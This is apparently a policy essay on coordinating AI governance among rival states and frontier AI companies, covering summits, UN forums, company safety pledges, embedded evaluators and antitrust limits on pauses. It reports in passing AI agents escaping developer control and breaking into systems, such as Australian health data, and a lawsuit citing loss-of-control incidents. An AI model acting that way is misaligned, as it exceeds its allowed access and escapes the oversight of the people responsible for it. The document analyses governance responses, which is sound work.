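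In February 2026, nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes a clear shift at the summits from governance and safety towards innovation and promoting national AI companies. Ethics and safety researchers now meet at side events, which have become more formal as the main programme has narrowed. The growing guest list may have contributed to the shift, but so may Trump's return to office between the Seoul and Paris summits and each host's choice of theme.

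REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of conferences started by the Netherlands and South Korea. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action at the first conference, in The Hague in 2023. In September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul, which included a call for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it, but two months later Xi affirmed a similar principle to Biden in Lima. He may have disliked other parts of the blueprint, or preferred to make the promise to the government whose reply mattered most to him. At the third conference, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

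Because signing is optional, drafters don't need to weaken a REAIM text until Washington and Beijing accept it. By contrast, the UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any of the 128 parties can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries at a week-long conference in Geneva in November 2026 wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

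Russian objections over procedure caused some formal sessions to be cancelled, according to diplomats quoted in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). On the last night, an argument over a few words lasted until after four in the morning. A diplomat from a country that wants new law called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

The number of parties is probably not to blame for this, since the three main opponents are all major arms producers. Even a small group of the most important military powers would have included the United States and Russia. In December 2024 the General Assembly, which can decide by vote, supported further work on autonomous weapons by 166 to 3, so probably only a few of the 128 parties stood in the way.

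Some observers and former military officials suggest states prepare to negotiate outside the consensus forum. Canada and its partners did this with landmines in the 1990s, after talks under the same convention had produced only partial limits. More than 160 states joined the resulting ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave it because they feared Russia. A large group can therefore write a strong rule without the great powers, but it will have trouble keeping members that border one of them.

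The network of government testing institutes, by contrast, consists mostly of friendly states, which makes technical work easier. Its founders in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The members dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. In an early joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method changed the results. That is useful to know before writing a common test, and a few specialists could discover it without a diplomatic conference. China is not a member and has its own association of research bodies for dealing with foreign institutes. It would have little reason to accept a test score from the network as neutral.

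China's own project is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Participants in the Brookings meeting later that month described it as mostly "optics", with no Western and few African members. The claim about Africa seems unfair, because Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) counts ten African states among the founders, more than a third of the total. The criticism that members have made no clear commitments is harder to dismiss, because the founding agreement mentions safe and fair AI without specifying what members must do about it.

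Unlike these bodies, the Security Council can adopt decisions that bind all UN members. France, which called the September 2026 briefing, argued that AI belongs before the Council because it makes expertise useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks more accessible (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). But a binding decision would need nine of the 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, which include the United States, China and Russia. Kratsios had just told the Council that he opposed global governance, so an American veto was very likely.

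The meeting did give technical experts an audience. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A Council debate may also make it harder for governments to ignore a subject, although they were already paying attention to AI that week. In the General Assembly's general debate, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned it, compared with five such statements four years earlier.

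### The scientific panel and the UN consultation

The UN panel's usefulness to rivals depends on who its members are. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. They came from more than 2,600 candidates and serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have a bigger role in nominating experts and a modest link to the panel's work, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

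Including governments and keeping them out both raise reasonable concerns. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) lets governments approve the summaries of its reports, which makes it harder for them to disown the findings later but slows the process. Its reports come out every six or seven years. The AI panel has to report every year, because a six-year-old assessment of AI would be nearly useless. Keeping governments out makes the panel faster, but they may feel less committed to its findings. It also doesn't make the panel independent of companies, since four of the 40 experts have their main jobs at large American technology firms.

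The panel's preliminary report was ready for the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In the months before, the UN had collected more than 1,500 written submissions, according to IT-Online. In those submissions, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

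The consultation is weak evidence of a clash between poor states that want AI and rich activists who fear it. The form, which appears in the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), listed seven themes and asked respondents to choose up to four. A theme presumably came first because more respondents ticked it, which doesn't show that they preferred it to the others. Every government that ticked capacity-building could also have ticked safety. Organisations in poorer countries care about safety too. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global South Alliance wrote that a successful Dialogue would define "AI red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody should accept.

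Different priorities can make agreement easier, because each side can give up something it values less. Suppose a richer country would lose 2 by providing computing power and training worth 4 to a poorer one, and the poorer country would lose 2 by adopting and enforcing an AI incident-reporting rule worth 4 to the richer one. Neither would do its part alone, but if both do, each gains 2. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes something similar, a long-term roadmap that combines risk management with fair access.

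Governments have offered money in exchange for joining a treaty before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but China and India stayed out because replacing the chemicals would cost them money. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Richer countries paid because Chinese and Indian factories could otherwise have undone the richer countries' cuts. Most countries have no comparable power over frontier AI. They can offer sites for data centres, minerals, customers and votes, and they can refuse to host models that others have restricted. That might be enough to get help with testing and training, but probably not large amounts of computing power.

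The other difficulty is keeping the promise of access. According to participants in the Brookings meeting, many members of the American-led Pax Silica initiative want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, because the American government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Washington could withdraw access from a country that had accepted burdensome rules to get it. China has mostly helped other countries by releasing models that anyone can download. This help is more believable because nobody can take the models back, but China can't make it conditional on a safety rule. Training a country's own model testers may be the best thing to offer, because the skills last and help the country follow the rule.

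### Starting with the states that hold the computing power

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities remain concentrated mainly in the United States and China. A limit on frontier AI that bound these two countries would cover most of what it needed to. In 2009 the Venezuelan writer Moisés Naím recommended inviting the smallest number of countries that could make the largest difference to a problem, an approach he called "minilateralism".

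A rough calculation favors a small group. Suppose two states hold 80% of the world's frontier AI, ten hold 95% and all 193 hold 100%, and each state accepts a limit with probability 0.95. Multiplying the share covered by the chance that everyone accepts gives 72% for two states, 57% for ten and almost nothing for 193. The shares are invented, and the calculation leaves out countries that join later, but a small group would still score higher under most plausible numbers.

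AEI's *Towards consensus on AI science and governance* argues that bodies that represent everyone and seek consensus are too slow for a rapidly changing technology, and that UN resolutions would mean little if the United States or China refused to comply. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* finds that major powers are starting to agree about the most catastrophic dangers. For example, China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for frontier risks, and Brazil and South Korea have passed laws. This supports a narrow start, though governments that list the same dangers may still disagree about who should stop doing what.

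The right small group should also include more than the two countries with the most computing power. A limit that relied on tracking chips would need Taiwan's help, and probably the Netherlands' too, because the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines, as CFG, a European think tank, notes.

### The case for everyone, and the complaint of those left out

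Universal talks have a practical advantage as well as a moral one. AI incidents can happen outside the countries where companies build the models. The agent that got into Australia's health data belonged to an American company, which Australia does not regulate as a domestic frontier laboratory. An incident definition written by the United States and China might cover their attacks on each other but not the Australian incident. States are also more likely to put a definition into law if they helped choose it, and a reporting system works better when more governments contribute reports.

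The UN talks are also less threatening than the American position suggests. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) stresses that the new UN mechanisms do not aim to enforce one universal approach. Kratsios fears that dialogue will gradually lead to something stronger, but the Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, and its first produced no text that a government had to accept. A more realistic worry is that it will produce nothing beyond discussion.

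Governments left out of small negotiating groups have reason to object that the rules may favour the members. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons recognised as nuclear powers only the five states that had tested a weapon before 1 January 1967. India called this discriminatory, refused to join and tested a device in 1974. An AI limit written by the present leaders could similarly preserve their lead. The countries most likely to resent it would be those closest to building frontier models themselves, perhaps India or Brazil, and their cooperation would soon matter. Somalia won't build a frontier model soon, but its president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned the Security Council of "digital colonialism" in September 2025, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

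Joining later doesn't necessarily solve this. Amending the 1963 test ban treaty required a majority that included the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. In 1991 non-nuclear states used their right to call a conference to try to extend the ban to underground tests. Seventy-four states voted to continue the effort, but the United States and Britain voted against it, and the treaty was not changed. The founders of an AI standard could reduce this problem by showing drafts to other governments before signing, and by letting the rules on amendments change as more countries gain advanced AI.

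Giving every government a seat would still leave out people whose governments do not speak for them. Stokel-Walker reports that critics of the UN commission that has no civil society members wrote an open letter saying state and corporate views alone cannot shape AI governance. Giulio Coppi of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, complained that the AI for Good summit had spent the week hearing what industry means by "good". Access Now planned its own event, "Not AI for Good".

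Civil society groups are unelected and select themselves. Some states would not accept them as equals, and in a consensus forum they would add more possible vetoes. Without a vote, they could still submit evidence, comment on drafts and report incidents that a government would rather hide. Such reports matter most in countries where officials control the press. Negotiators working in secret can't invite comments until they have a draft to show, and by then the parties may refuse to reopen it.

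The two approaches can cover different subjects. Washington and Beijing can settle how to warn each other without waiting for the other 191 members of the UN. But a definition of "incident" would be more useful if Australia, Kenya and Brazil used it too, and neither power would lose anything by asking them. The second Global Dialogue, in 2027, would be a convenient place to ask, since most of the world's governments will probably be there and nobody will have to sign anything.

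## Agreements between competing AI companies

Several of the private companies that build frontier AI have tried to agree on safety rules among themselves. They face much the same problem as rival states, since a company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors to the others. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, adds that each laboratory may think itself more careful than its competitors and so decide to keep going. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop their largest training runs for six months, but none did.

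Unlike states, companies are subject to a government. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #173* reports that in June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The White House could not have stopped a Chinese laboratory that way. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Companies can also sign contracts that courts will enforce, which ought to solve the commitment problem Fearon found between states, but competition law may forbid the contracts that would help most.

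### What companies have promised governments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the same promises to the British and South Korean governments. Each would publish a framework naming the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and explain how it would keep risks below them. In the extreme case, a company that could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies agreed to follow the same procedure, but each chose its own thresholds.

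Zhipu, a Beijing company, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the start, and two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. Signatories were due to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. By December 2025, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies that had published one, none of them Chinese. The US government had put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, which is unlikely to have made the company keener to satisfy Western readers. Within China, however, 17 companies, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that a Chinese industry association had drawn up.

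The Western record is uneven too. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft safety framework ready for the Paris summit. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its promises. The commitments don't designate anyone to judge compliance, so nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

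Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord adds no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

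Under the accord, each company is responsible for controlling its own models, whatever the others do. The companies therefore don't have to monitor one another, and the accord raises few problems under competition law, but it does not limit how fast they develop AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it has no common auditor or testing method. But the companies promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could eventually turn their six private policies into a shared one.

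### Warnings and tests between rivals

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about flaws in their models, attempts to misuse them, and dangerous capabilities. Sharing this information is fairly easy because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. A company that warns its rivals gives away little and can expect warnings in return. The agreement doesn't limit what any member may build.

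In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each company relaxed some of its normal safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests such as planning an attack, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did about as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude seldom made things up but refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of the questions but also got more wrong.

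A few weeks before the two companies published these results, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of use, while saying it would still allow safety tests. Competitors can therefore test each other's models even during a dispute. But these models were already on sale, and a limit on development would require evidence about unreleased models, which the companies guard much more closely.

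### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees can't bind their employers, but a company leader soon backed their cause. That September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

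Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this reply outlined no specific policy.

By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published.

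On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised. He seems right, since employees get more than four months of selected access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the September pledge.

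The evaluators' independence is also in doubt, because the companies choose them. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, which already had a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had written an open letter opposing this sort of commercial tie. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also objects that METR, which takes no money from AI companies, gets some from a charity whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. That objection is weaker, because METR doesn't lose business if Anthropic dislikes a report.

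### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. With narrow exceptions, the promise applied regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic dropped it in version 3 of the policy, from February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

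Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also argued that no single company could put some of the strongest safeguards in place by itself. In an essay published in June, it added that pausing alone would only change who was in front, and that letting the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

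Critics thought Anthropic was abandoning a promise just as it was about to become burdensome. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, included the change in a list of reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for, and Mowshowitz reproduces that list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which don't say that a company may continue past its own thresholds because a rival is close behind.

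Anthropic's reasons are good, but most of them were available in 2023, when it already had competitors. The pledge had since become more likely to constrain the company, so its next unconditional promise deserves less trust than its first. Its later conduct is more reassuring. In November 2026 it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

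Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and a six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. A company that slows down alone expects its rivals to keep releasing models, as Google did with four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic gave up, because they don't know whether it would have been ready to start in November.

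### "We will if they will"

Anthropic's June essay replaced the 2023 pledge with a conditional one. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a promise is much easier to keep than the earlier one because the company gives up nothing until the others do, which protects it from being exploited.

Two companies can each sincerely promise to stop if the other does, yet keep racing because each is waiting for the other to go first. They need to agree on a date, on what counts as stopping, and on who decides when work may resume. Each also needs a way to check that the other has stopped. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, notes that a data centre training its own successor looks exactly the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

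Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that its rival will stop training, and needs to be two-thirds sure before stopping itself, as in the earlier example of a trust threshold. Inspectors, who would catch a secret training run 30% of the time, find nothing. Out of 100 such rivals, 50 would have stopped, 15 would be caught cheating, and 35 would be cheating unnoticed. The clean report raises the company's estimate only to 50 out of 85, or 59%, so it should keep training. A clean report would justify stopping only if inspectors caught at least half of secret training runs.

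Inspectors can also make an agreement fail by accusing innocent companies. If two companies pause but promise to resume at the first report of cheating, and each has a 10% chance every month of receiving a false report, the pause has only about a 28% chance of lasting six months. A sensible agreement would therefore require them to investigate a report before either resumes.

A company can also make a conditional promise without giving anything up if it expects the condition never to be met. Helping others observe its work is better evidence of sincerity. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and Anthropic let METR work inside the company before its rivals had done anything similar. METR now works inside OpenAI too, so one organisation could in principle tell each company whether the other had stopped. Neither company has publicly asked METR to do this,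 and Google, Meta and xAI would have to accept an inspector as well.

### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but whatever the reason for them, they condemn some kinds outright, such as agreements to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as one of these, because competitors would be promising each other not to develop or sell products. He compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a pause begins when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

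| Form of pause | What the companies agree with each other | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Nothing | Low |
| Each hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Nothing directly, but one company's failure halts another's work | Intermediate |
| All sign a joint agreement | To stop together, notify and verify | High |
| A law requires them to stop | Nothing | Very low |

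The features that would make a pause work, such as binding commitments and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Arguing that the agreement is for safety might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards agreements to reduce catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company over an alleged pact to slow development, according to Hetzscholdt's *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (2026).

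American antitrust officials mostly say that safety work needs no exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concern. He alluded to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems.

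Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report that the three companies had been talking for several weeks and that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Those talks appeared to concern safety cooperation. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) explains that Amodei wanted a waiver to discuss joint limits on the pace of AI development, so he and OpenAI can both be right about the law. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. This is mostly the kind of cooperation that was least likely to be illegal.

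Companies also lack general guidance on collaborating with competitors. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on the subject in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked the public what should replace the guidelines, and the Justice Department said the withdrawal had left businesses without guidance in an important area.

European law is more explicit about this problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that limit or control "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission accepted some of their other cooperation, such as agreeing on a common size for the filler neck of the cleaning-fluid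 tank.

A pause for safety would have the opposite purpose, but it too would be an agreement between rivals not to use technology they had. The treaty allows such agreements if, among other conditions, consumers receive a fair share of the benefits and competition survives. It is uncertain how a European court would treat an AI pause. The Commission's 2023 guidelines are more favorable to common tests. Under them, an agreement on standards is normally lawful if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and access to the standard is on fair terms.

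### Do safety pacts protect the leaders?

Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls his plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, shared thresholds carry the same danger, because a company that helps set one can influence when a competitor's model passes it.

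This argument is strongest where a rule costs every company about the same. A start-up would find lawyers, risk reports and resident evaluators much harder to afford than Google would. The argument is weaker against the rule Anthropic has adopted for itself, which bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from helping to build its successors for 14 days, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If that law also covered only models that advance the frontier, it would delay the leader but not a company still catching up. A cap on the capability of all models would protect the leaders more, since nobody could overtake them.

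According to Fortune (2026), Amodei told critics that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, and that whether regulation helps incumbents depends on what the rules are. A draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in the autumn would have overridden significant parts of state law, which established companies often want. But in his November essay, Amodei says that federal rules should be a minimum and that complying with them should not protect AI companies from being sued. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, though he doubts that the proposed risk reports would be hard to game.

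## Choosing the subject and writing the common text

AI companies agreed to warn each other about flaws in their models because a company gives up little by sending a warning and may receive one in return. Governments that distrust one another look for similar subjects, because before they write a common text they need something they can share without strengthening a rival.

### What a government can safely share

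Sharing a safety technique with a rival can prevent an accident in its laboratory that would hurt both countries, but it can also improve the rival's AI. Suppose such an accident would do your country 10 units of harm, and your technique would cut its probability from 5% to 2%. Sharing the technique then prevents 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 units of expected harm to you. If it also makes the rival's models more useful, and this does you 0.5 units of harm, sharing leaves you worse off. Safety techniques often have this side effect. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model to give answers they prefer, made models better behaved and also much easier to sell.

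Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask whether a proposed cooperation would make the most advanced AI more capable, help the rival more than your own side, reveal secrets (including ones unrelated to AI), or let the rival do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They rate four areas of work by risk.

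| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival catch up | Reveals secrets | Lets the rival do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (ways of checking claims about AI) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (written definitions and procedures) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
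| Evaluations (tests of what models can do) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the best subject for parties that distrust one another because they mostly write down what everyone already knows. Verification is nearly as good, since it checks existing claims instead of discovering something new. Shared infrastructure is the worst because a rival could use computers meant for safety research to build something dangerous.

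These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the paper does not compare the benefits of the four areas. Two of the researchers work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS dialogues, so they may be more hopeful than the average official. The low ratings also assume that negotiators will leave out whatever is sensitive. Parties learn nothing new from a protocol limited to common knowledge, so its value has to come from everybody using the same one. Common use is enough to make a definition of "incident" worthwhile, but not a new method of controlling AI agents.

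### The locks that America described and the ones it kept

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, studied a similar choice in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from arming a weapon. American officials wanted Soviet weapons to have them too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the idea in a public speech in December 1962. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the warheads worked.

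The United States did not share the locks on its warheads with China in the 1990s or with Pakistan after 2001. By then the locks were much more complicated and sat deep inside the weapon, so an engineer could hardly explain the lock without explaining the weapon around it. Ding stresses this difference in complexity. A government can share a simple idea in a speech, but sharing complex equipment usually requires engineers from both countries to work together, which they will do only if they have built up some trust.

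Washington instead gave Pakistan about $100 million in other help, including training, helicopters and night-vision equipment. Pakistani officials had their own reason to be wary of American locks, which might have contained a hidden switch for disabling the warheads.

American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began exchanging methods of guarding nuclear material in 1994. The exchange ended in 1999, after a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Guarding material was a safe subject by any of the four tests, but that did not protect the cooperation from a dispute about something else.

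### Incident reports, tests, weights and security

Two governments can safely agree on a definition of an AI incident, because the definition reveals nothing about their models. Incident reports are more sensitive, because an account of how an AI agent broke into a network describes a weakness that others could exploit before the owner repairs it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an incident standard also has to specify who receives which information. A first warning could give only the time, the kind of system affected and whether the agent was still active, and a later report could describe the method after the repair.

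Rivals can share some test methods more safely than others. They lose little by sharing tests of whether a model invents facts, but tests of whether it can help somebody make a biological weapon contain expert knowledge that a rival may lack. The techniques testers use to draw out a model's best performance can also be valuable in themselves. For example, telling a model to think step by step improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Governments could therefore share the software that runs tests and the rules for reporting scores, while each keeps its most dangerous questions and best techniques to itself.

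Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. No government could justify giving a rival the weights of its best unreleased model as a safety measure. Rival governments could still agree on a standard for protecting weights, covering the hardware that stores them and ways for an outsider to confirm that the protection works without seeing the weights.

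Shared security techniques most resemble the nuclear locks, but they have an added drawback. Washington would benefit if criminals could not steal a dangerous model from a Chinese laboratory, but the same protection would keep out American spies. Each government would have to decide whether it feared theft by a third party more than not knowing what its rival was building.

Encryption offers a precedent, since countries have long agreed on common rules through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) while building their own equipment. But their delegates also consider who wrote the rules. In 2018 they refused to add two encryption methods designed by America's National Security Agency to an ISO standard, and some of the objections came from American allies. Documents leaked in 2013 had suggested that the agency planted a weakness in an earlier standard. Bucknall and colleagues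 recommend developing shared tools in the open and paying people to find flaws, which would make it harder to hide a weakness.

### One draft for both sides

Once negotiators have chosen a subject, they need to agree on wording, and rivals who each bring a draft tend to defend their own and attack the other's. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger studied this habit in the 1980s by asking Americans about a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. When told that the plan came from President Reagan, 90% of people thought it was even-handed or good for the United States, but only 44% did when told it came from Gorbachev.

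A single negotiating text avoids this problem, because a mediator writes the draft and both sides criticise it. President Jimmy Carter used the method at Camp David in September 1978, during 13 days of talks with President Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Prime Minister Menachem Begin of Israel. Sadat and Begin quarrelled so badly in their first meetings that Carter kept them apart for most of the remaining time. His team wrote a draft, took it to each delegation separately and asked what was wrong with it, not whether they would accept it. The team then revised the draft and came back.

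*Getting to Yes*, a negotiation handbook by Roger Fisher and William Ury, reports about 23 drafts. Criticising a draft did not commit Sadat or Begin to anything, so they could reveal what mattered to them without offering a concession. Each had to make only one large decision, at the end, when Carter could tell him that the other was ready to accept.

The leaders at Camp David could not agree on Jerusalem even after 23 drafts, so they addressed it in side letters. Sadat wrote that Arab Jerusalem was part of the West Bank, and Begin wrote that the city was Israel's indivisible capital. An early version of the American letter nearly ended the talks because it repeated Washington's view that East Jerusalem was occupied territory. Carter changed it to say that the American position was still the one two ambassadors had stated at the UN in 1967 and 1969, without repeating what they had said.

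A similar procedure might suit the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026. Nobody is known to have tried it, so the wording and the objections below are invented.

| Draft | Wording | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each government warns the other of any serious AI incident. | Washington fears having to report every company's failures. Beijing asks who decides what is serious. |
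| 2 | Each warns the other when an AI agent escapes its developer's control and enters a computer system in the other's country. | Both fear that a warning will read as a confession. |
| 3 | As in draft 2, within 24 hours of discovery. A warning is not an admission of responsibility and need not describe the method of entry. | Both can live with it. |

The third draft is much narrower than the first. It would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, for example. A mediator would have to judge whether getting a rule that both governments would follow justified the lost coverage.

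### Trading one subject for another

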